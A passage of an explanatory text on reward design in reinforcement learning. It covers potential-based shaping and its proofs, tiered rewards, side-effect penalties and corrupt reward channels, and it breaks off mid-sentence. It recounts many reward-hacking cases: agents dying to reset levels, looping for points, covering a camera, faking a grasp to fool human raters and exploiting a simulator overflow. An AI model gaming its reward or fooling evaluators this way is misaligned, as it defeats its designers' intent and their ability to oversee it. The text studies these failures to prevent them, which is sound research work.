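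The penalty must also cover every way the agent can return to collect the reward again. In Road Runner, penalizing the agent for running in the wrong direction would not prevent the exploit, because the bird returns to the start of the level by dying. In 2017, researchers trained a second network on human examples to block the actions that got the bird killed. The agent learned to get the bird killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the second network failed to block those actions.

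Some designers use penalties instead of bonuses. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to make a simulated skeleton with a prosthetic leg walk. One team wanted its agent to bend its knees, avoid crossing its legs and point its feet in the direction of travel. When the team rewarded such behavior, the agent pursued those rewards at the expense of the real task, so the team switched to penalties for getting these things wrong. An agent can't gain by repeating a loop that brings only penalties. But if it receives nothing except penalties, it may do best by ending the run as soon as possible, even by falling over. This team's agent could still gain by continuing, because walking at the right speed earned 10 points per step.

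To stop an agent from gaining reward by going in circles, the designer needs penalties that cancel the bonuses on every possible route back to an earlier state, including routes nobody has thought of. The designer can do this by assigning a number to each state and making the bonus or penalty for each step equal to the change in that number.

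## Paying for progress without creating a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what this kind of bonus does to the best policy. Klassen's slides present their paper. A *potential function* Φ attaches a number to each state, and the extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent trains on R + F, the task's own reward plus this shaping reward. The action a doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so F depends only on how the state changes. The designer can choose any function of the state as Φ. For the bicycle, an obvious choice is minus the distance to the goal.

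Klassen applies the formula to the four-state row, with no discounting. The potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. The table compares the result with the earlier bonus of 3 for each step to the right.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for each step right | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Step into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
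| One step right and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first state | 97 | 106 | 106 |

An agent that goes straight to the goal gets the same bonus as before. An agent that steps back loses the bonus it gained, so it loses 2 points on each lap of the loop, just as it would with no bonus.

When rewards are discounted, the γ in the formula is needed to prevent a loop. Suppose the delivery robot has a potential of 10 when the parcel is aboard and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. It earns 9 points for lifting the parcel and loses 10 for dropping it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If the bonus were simply Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the robot would earn 10 for lifting the parcel and take a discounted loss of 9 for dropping it, so it could gain a point each time it repeated the cycle.

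### Why the best policy stays the best

Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount.

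A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s₀ earns a total bonus of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). This total is zero without discounting and can be slightly above or below zero with it. Single steps within the loop can still earn a bonus. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. An agent still can't raise its return by looping, because it would have received the same total bonus for doing anything else.

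The four-state row at γ = 0.999 is a good test because the bonus for stepping right made looping far more valuable than going to the goal. With the potential-based bonus and a potential of 0 at the goal, stepping back and forth forever is worth −1,000 and going to the goal is worth 96.7, the same as with no bonus.

Klassen's slides prove the result for the best policy in another way. Let Q*(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward and everything after it:

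Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides.
2. Inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again.
3. Move the subtracted γΦ(s′) inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action. The equation is now

   Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

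4. Notice that R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the shaped reward. The function Q* − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal values for the shaped task.

In any one state, the bonus lowers the value of every action by the same Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. It also lowers the value of every policy in that state by Φ(s), so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too, and a policy that is 5 points worse than the best without the bonus is still 5 points worse with it.

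The slides add two conditions for tasks without discounting. The task must have an end state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The four-state row breaks the second condition, since an agent could step back and forth forever. The conclusion still holds there, because that agent would lose 2 points on every round trip.

### Why other bonuses carry no guarantee

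A designer can safely multiply all rewards by the same positive number or add a potential-based bonus. The 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell also proves a converse, that any other transformation may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process).

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) begin with the requirement that the bonuses sum to zero around every cycle. Without discounting, a designer can recover a potential from bonuses that meet this requirement. The designer gives one state a potential of 0, and the potential of every other state is the total bonus along a route to it from that first state. Every route gives the same total, because any two routes to the same state form cycles with the same way back, and both cycles sum to zero. The bonus for each step is then the change in potential.

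If a cycle has a positive total, there is a task in which the agent will go around it forever and ignore the goal. A negative total can also do harm. If a task gives a robot a small reward for patrolling a building, the penalty it collects on each round could make it stay where it is.

The converse applies only to a bonus that has to be safe in every task. A designer who knows the task may be able to use other bonuses safely. In the four-state row, for example, a bonus of 2 for stepping right isn't potential-based, but the step penalties make it harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

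Many designers still add bonuses without that guarantee, and so do language models that write reward functions for other agents. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards leave out the discount correction and may include extra terms such as stagnation penalties. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route the agent prefers.

### Choosing a potential

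The proof allows any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy, V*(s). In the four-state row, those values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. With these potentials, every step to the right and the step into the goal earn 0, while every step to the left earns −2. The agent can then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. A designer who already knew V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of it can also help.

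Ng, Harada and Russell tried this on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an agent heading for the goal would get about 0.8 squares closer per step, which gives the potential

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in moves) / 0.8

On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Each square of progress raises the potential by 1.25. After the 1-point penalty for every move, the agent gains 0.25 points for moving closer and loses 2.25 for moving away. The agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping. Halving the potential also helped, even though the halved values were far from the true ones.

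In a second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags collected, n, and the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t was an estimate of the number of steps needed. Each flag therefore raised the potential by t/5. The agents again learned faster, both with this potential and with a more finely tuned one. This is a safe way to reward subgoals because, if an agent could put a flag back to collect it again, it would lose the bonus when it put the flag back.

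*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that processes images and text, instead of having a designer choose them. The best policy stays the same even if the model's estimates of how close a state is to the goal are wrong, as long as every state where a run can end has a potential of zero.

### The same effect from different starting values

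*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that an agent can get the benefit of the bonus without receiving it. The proof uses Q-learning, which resembles Sarsa but corrects each estimate using the best next action instead of the one the agent takes.

He compares two learners. The first receives the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their estimates.

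The four-state row shows how this works. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting and the first learner's estimates all start at 0. Both learners step right from the first state to the second:

First learner: −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2

Second learner: −1 + 3 − 0 = 2

The 3 in the first line is the shaping reward, and the 3 in the second line is the initial estimate for the second state. Both learners raise their estimate for stepping right by 0.2. If they then step back, the first learner's error is −1 − 3 + 0.2 − 0 = −3.8, and the second learner's is −1 + 0.2 − 3 = −3.8. Wiewiora proves by induction that the corrections match after any number of steps.

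The second learner's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate or doing so except for an occasional random choice, use only the differences between those estimates. Under these rules, the two learners behave identically.

A bad potential does no lasting damage to a learner that keeps training, because the potential acts like a first estimate, which training can correct. Wiewiora suggests that when the states are few enough to list in a table, designers should set the initial values instead of using a potential.

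The equivalence also shows how shaping can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows only polynomially when the estimates are too high, at least in deterministic environments, because actions the agent has tried turn out worse than estimated and it moves on to others.

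Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to every learning rule. The proof is for estimates stored in a table, where correcting one entry doesn't change the others. In a neural network, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. The equivalence of behaviour can also fail if the agent chooses actions by the size of the estimates instead of the differences between them.

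### Advice about actions, changing potentials and the end of a run

A designer may want to recommend an action instead of a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Forbes and colleagues explain that the learned value of each action is now lower by Φ(s, a), which is largest for the recommended action. To make the right choice, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it compares actions, so the advice works by changing how the agent chooses.

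Potentials can also change during training, for example as the designer's estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the best policy stays the same if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Otherwise the potentials of the states in between no longer cancel.

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions to turn any ordinary reward function into a potential-based one. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later found that this method guarantees the right choice only for the first action of a run, and later actions may be worse than the best ones. Behboudian and colleagues instead reduce the shaping reward to zero over the course of training. This restores the original task, but the agent also loses the help that the shaping reward provided.

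The end of a run needs special care because the total bonus after N steps includes γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent can influence which state it ends in. Suppose the delivery robot's run also ends if its battery runs out. If having the parcel aboard has a potential of 10 and there is no discounting, a robot that runs out of battery in the corridor with the parcel keeps 10 points without delivering it. Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every run. The robot then loses the 10 points whether its battery runs out or it delivers the parcel, but the delivery still earns the task's own reward of 100.

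### What happens in training

The theorem describes the best policy, but an agent may take a long time to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by leading exploration away from useful states. According to slides from Brown University, the damage is limited because the best policy doesn't change. However, the training budget may run out before the agent finds that policy.

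*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured the difference between the two. An agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by either a wall or a line of lava, with one opening. Stepping into lava ended the run with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five window of nearby squares. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts a policy in small steps.

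The researchers compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and one based on the length of the shortest walkable path. They also tested a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but didn't penalize it for moving away. They did ten training runs for each combination, and the table gives the average success rate at the end.

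| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

The naive bonus failed in all 20 runs, and the trained agents looped in almost every test. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever is worth up to about 2 points, while reaching the goal gives less than 1. Most agents trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, learned to reach the goal.

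On the lava task, agents without shaping usually failed because they never found the opening. The shortest-path potential led them through it, while the straight-line potential could lead them towards the lava. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was borderline significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Computing the shortest-path potential requires a map of the whole grid, which a designer may not have outside a simulator.

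Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. With the larger view, 23% of runs in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. This is probably because both potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of a run, where they had to be zero, so dying raised the potential at once. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a bonus of about 0.5 for a step into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned what it gives up by dying. These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but a real robot could be destroyed.

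On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 agents trained without shaping learned it. The researchers first suspected a side effect of discounting. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still gets a small positive bonus at every step, here up to about 0.01 at the starting distance. In the failed runs, an agent that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The researchers added 1 to every potential except at the end of the run, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of the ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

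Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite two other recent results, which are also mixed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that adding a constant to the potential affects learning even though it doesn't affect the best policy. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

### A running robot, curiosity and safety rules

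Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the method on a much harder task, training a simulated two-legged robot to run at a commanded speed and direction. Besides the task's own rewards, they used three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. In one version, the robot earned these rewards at every step for being near the targets. In the other, the three terms served as potentials, so the robot earned reward for getting nearer.

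Over ten training runs per version, the potential-based rewards only slightly improved learning speed and the score on the task's own rewards. The results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct rewards and 2.025 without shaping. The main benefit was that the potential-based version was far less sensitive to the weight of each shaping term, which the researchers varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large direct rewards, the robot pursued the shaping targets at the expense of running. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

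The researchers chose a target height of 0.6 metres for the robot by hand. With direct rewards, it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres. With potential-based rewards, which left it freer to depart from their guess, it averaged 0.639 metres.

However, these experiments don't use the exact formula. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent continued to discount at 0.99. This can be rewritten as

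Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The expression in brackets is the exact potential-based bonus. The last term directly rewards the state with one hundredth of its potential. Adding this term gives up the strict guarantee, but its influence on the best policy is small if the potential is small compared with the task's own rewards.

Curiosity bonuses are harder to convert, because they depend on everything the agent has seen. No fixed potential of the current state could describe the reward received by the agent that stayed to watch random images on a screen. Forbes and colleagues extended the theory to potentials that can depend on an agent's whole history, with a condition on what happens at the end of each run. They used it to convert existing curiosity bonuses. In two small grid environments, the converted bonuses stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some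 cases they sped up training. The proof requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's future behaviour, which rules out most rewards for "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions influence later states.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026), a safety study, shows how much the choice of potential still matters. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that takes over when the risk of breaking a safety rule gets too high. The backup policy is penalized only when the agent breaks the rule, so its learning signal is sparse. To make the signal denser, Goodall and Belardinelli tried two kinds of shaping on a grid task. Both used a small automaton, a set of stages that tracks how close the agent is to a violation.

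The first kind gave each stage a value based on how close it was to a violation. It made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a worse policy. The second kind based the value on how many stages separated the current one from the starting stage, which encouraged the agent to return to safety quickly. It made learning more stable and led to the best policy. The researchers then repeated the test with a simpler learner that combines reward and safety penalties in a single score. The first kind made this learner so cautious that it earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and performance.

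The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will reach the best policy in the time available, so these results don't contradict it. The more successful shaping may not meet the theorem's conditions, because it assigns an infinite value to stages in which the agent has broken the rule, and the usual proof requires bounded potentials. Since this comparison covers only one environment, it is weak evidence about which potentials work best in general.

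### Errors in the task reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward as written, even when that policy isn't what the designer wants. In the boat race, the targets in the lagoon were part of the task reward. Suppose OpenAI had added a potential that rose as the boat moved around the course and returned to zero at the end of the run. A boat that circled in the lagoon and a boat that finished the race would have received the same total bonus, so circling would still have earned the higher return.

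The vacuum cleaner has the same problem if its task reward is one point each time it sucks up dirt. If the potential is the number of clean squares and there is no discounting, the robot earns an extra point for cleaning a square and loses it for dumping the dirt back. The bonus and penalty cancel, but the robot keeps the original point from every lap, so looping still earns far more than cleaning both squares and stopping.

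A good potential might help the agent find these loops sooner. To remove them, the designer has to change which policy is best, and a potential-based bonus can't do that.

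## How rewards on states fail

Switching from an action reward to a state reward changes which policy is best, but the new best policy may not be what the designer wants either. An agent can sometimes collect more reward by waiting near a goal than by reaching it, or lose less by giving up than by going on. The reward can also depend on the wrong property of the world or leave out a property that matters. Even a well-chosen reward fails if the agent can fool whatever measures the state.

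### Waiting near the goal and giving up

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every step it spends close to a goal and 10 points for arriving, which ends the run. Both rewards depend only on where the robot is. At γ = 0.95, staying close forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points, twice as much as finishing immediately. A robot that waits n steps and then finishes gets 20 − 10γⁿ points, so each step of delay raises its return. Finishing immediately is the best policy only if γ is below 0.9.

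In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They saw a similar failure while designing the reward. Some agents held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for holding stopped before the reward for stacking began. In the final version, a held brick earned at least 0.25 and a stacked one earned 1. If the values were similar in earlier versions, stacking was the better policy, but an agent had to give up some reward before it could discover that.

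The final version of the reward filled the gap by rising from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick came closer to its place on the other brick. When runs began with both bricks on the table, agents learned the whole task only with this version. Popov and colleagues also trained agents without intermediate rewards by starting each run from a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained agent. A reward only for stacking was then enough.

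Penalties can cause the opposite problem, where an agent ends the run early to avoid further penalties. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, still gets 10 points for reaching the goal, and can end the run in one step by driving down a stairwell. At γ = 0.95, a robot 10 or more steps from the goal loses less by driving down the stairs.

Both problems arise because the agent gets nothing after a run ends. Ending the run lowers its total reward if the steps it would otherwise take earn positive rewards, and raises it if they earn negative ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for idealised agents, which seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged if runs never end, but otherwise it can turn an agent that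 avoids the stairwell into one that heads for it.

Some training methods introduce this bias by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, one network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and a formula turns its output into the agent's reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that formulas that give only positive rewards make agents prolong their runs, while a common logarithmic formula gives only negative rewards, which makes them stop early. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a reward for the end state as well, instead of leaving it at zero.

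Such a bias is easy to miss when it suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020) adapts a test for it from Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs runs, or always cuts them short, does well in only one.

A designer can also end runs early on purpose. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to move, ends a run when the character's head or torso touches the ground and gives no reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling, provided that staying up would have earned positive rewards. Ending the run early also keeps the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

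### How large the rewards should be

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) looked for state rewards that make a chosen policy both the best one and quick to learn. They first generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square. Only about 5,000 of them (0.05%) made the chosen policy the best one, and even among those, learning speed varied widely.

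They then wrote a linear program to find rewards between −1 and 1 that make the chosen action in each state better than any alternative by the largest possible margin. The program also requires the same actions to be best for an agent that discounts more heavily, so that the right choice depends less on distant rewards.

One experiment compared several rewards on a row of 60 states with the goal at one end and γ = 0.95. When agents received 1 point at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the smallest margin between the values of the best and next-best actions was 0.0024. When they instead received a penalty of 1 for each step, the smallest margin was 0.0485, and they learned faster. With the penalty, their starting value estimates of 0 were too high, which encourages exploration.

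Rewards for subgoals helped only when Sowerby and colleagues chose them carefully. They placed a subgoal at every third state. When each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. Agents learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. In the densest version, where every state had its own reward, the linear program kept all the intermediate rewards negative, so the agent couldn't gain reward by staying short of the goal. Negative rewards were safe here because a run could end only at the goal.

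The linear program guarantees that the chosen policy is the best one, but it needs that policy and the environment's transition probabilities as inputs. The general lessons may be more useful than the program, although they come from small environments and mostly from one learning algorithm.

In 2024, Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, offered a rule that doesn't require the transition probabilities. The designer sorts states into bad, ordinary and goal states, where reaching a bad state or a goal ends the run. The rewards must satisfy

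r(bad) < r(ordinary)/(1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the value of staying in ordinary states forever. If ordinary states give 1 point and γ = 0.95, that value is 20, so the goal must give more than 20 for the agent to prefer finishing. If ordinary states give −1, the value is −20, so the stairwell must give less than −20. If the stairwell gives −21, a robot 20 steps from the goal can expect about −9 for continuing to the goal and −21 for driving down the stairs.

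Putting the three rewards in the right order doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of rewards for the small grid, always with lava lowest and the goal highest. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was *dominated*, meaning that some other policy was at least as likely to have reached the goal by any given time, no more likely to have hit the lava, and better on at least one of these counts.

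With a tiered reward, the best policy is never dominated, but this guarantee doesn't settle trade-offs. If one policy has a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal and an 8% higher chance of hitting lava than another, neither dominates the other, and the agent may choose the one the designer likes less.

The rule extends to more than three tiers, for example to reward subgoals, but the rewards quickly become very negative. Every reward must be zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as that of the next better tier. With six tiers and γ = 0.95, the formula that Zhou and colleagues use can give rewards of 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1.

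Agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a simple step penalty in every experiment. But for neural networks, the researchers had to scale the rewards to between −1 and 0, which made the rewards for the better tiers almost indistinguishable. In a four-room maze, using more than five tiers slowed learning.

### The wrong property

A tiered reward helps only if the designer sorts the states by the right property. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of programs that did well on a property nobody really wanted. Like the Q*bert agents, these programs evolve using an overall score instead of a reward for each step, but a designer can also base that score on the wrong property.

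In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them quickly for a short time. Some added a somersault to travel farther. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

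Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground, but it also occasionally produced tall towers that didn't move at all. He then switched to the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better without jumping. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole, and it toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung into the air.

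Krcah's second score fixed the fault he knew about but introduced another. Judging by the scores alone, the result looked like a great success, and he discovered the trick only by watching the creatures.

The robot arm that stacked bricks had a similar problem. Popov and colleagues gave a grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they expected to happen only if the arm was holding it. At one stage they calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. If the point is on the underside, for example, flipping the brick raises that point without a grasp.

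### What the reward leaves out

A reward can also measure the right property and ignore everything else. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program that designed a lens system twice as good as solutions that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. The design met all the formal requirements, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

The same omission can cause damage when an agent acts in the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on where the box is, breaking the vase doesn't reduce it, so the robot will break the vase even to save a single step. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be too many other things in the room to list.

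*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this problem. An agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up. A separate score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is stuck in a corner.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty that doesn't require a list of fragile objects. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times a penalty d, where β sets how much side effects matter. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b:

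d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0), summed over all states s

|S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. The penalty is therefore the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, compared with the baseline. Suppose a world has ten states, all within reach from the baseline. If the agent pushes the box into a corner and can then reach only four of them, the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1. The agent will still do something irreversible, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

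The effect of a penalty for irreversible changes depends heavily on the baseline state used for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues first tried the state at the start of the run. In one of their tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

In another test, the penalty was based on how much the world differed from the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

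The recommended baseline assumes that the agent took all its earlier actions but did nothing in its latest step. The method also simulates what would happen next, to catch delayed effects such as a vase that falls off the belt two steps later. With this baseline, the penalized agent avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests.

A known weakness of this baseline is that doing nothing can be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. The exact penalty also requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

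The tests may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the β for each test that gave the best result on the hidden score. A designer who has forgotten about the vase can't choose β this way, because they have no such score.

### When the measurement is wrong

So far the reward has depended on the actual state of the world, but in practice it depends on a sensor, a program or a person's judgement, any of which can be wrong. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes instead of cleaning.

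Russell and Norvig's reward for clean squares could fail in this way if a camera on the robot vacuum cleaner does the counting, and a square counts as clean unless the camera detects dirt on it. A robot that covers its camera in the first step gets 2 points for each of the 1,000 steps, or 2,000 in all. A robot that cleans the floor still gets 1,998, so the best policy under this reward leaves the floor dirty.

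Amodei and colleagues note that capping the reward wouldn't help, because the robot with its eyes closed never collects more than the normal maximum. In theory, a designer can always write an equivalent of the true reward using only the robot's actions and observations. But this reward might have to depend on everything the robot has seen and done, which often makes it too complicated to use.

Errors in a simulator can have the same effect. Lehman and colleagues recount that in 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for putting less force on the plane and pilot. Almost immediately, the program got nearly perfect scores by applying forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero.

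People can misjudge a state too. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

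### A model of corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put cases like these into a single mathematical model. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the intended reward. The agent receives only an observed reward:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state, and it may leave the reward unchanged in most of them. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state Cₛ turns any true reward into 1. *Regret* measures an agent's performance by how much less true reward it gets than the best policy would.

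"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. If a state's true reward is Ṙ(s) in the first world, it is 1 − Ṙ(s) in the mirror world, and the corruption is changed so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any policy that does better in one world does worse in the other by the same amount.

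The reward for showering could be false and the reward for baking cakes true, or the reverse, because the household robot's observations fit both possibilities.

Everitt and colleagues then added assumptions to make the problem easier. They assumed that the designers have made certain the reward is correct in some safe states, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. Even so, an ordinary reinforcement learner can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states outside the safe set, its average regret can be 0.99 per step.

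More surprisingly, the same can happen to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, as in inverse reward design. Its goal is the true reward, but it cannot find out which observed rewards are false.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. A normal reinforcement learner learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the sensor fails. If the robot can also ask someone in the kitchen, it can check the sensor. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states give wrong observations, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states in total. In the second case, the majority of observations must be right.

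This works for errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, but it doesn't remove a supervisor's own mistakes. If everyone sees the robot's gripper through the same badly placed camera, a majority vote will confirm that the robot is grasping the object even when it only appears to be.

The other way out is *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold δ. If corrupt states are rare and good ones common, it will probably choose a good one. Under the same assumptions as before, the average regret with the best threshold is at most

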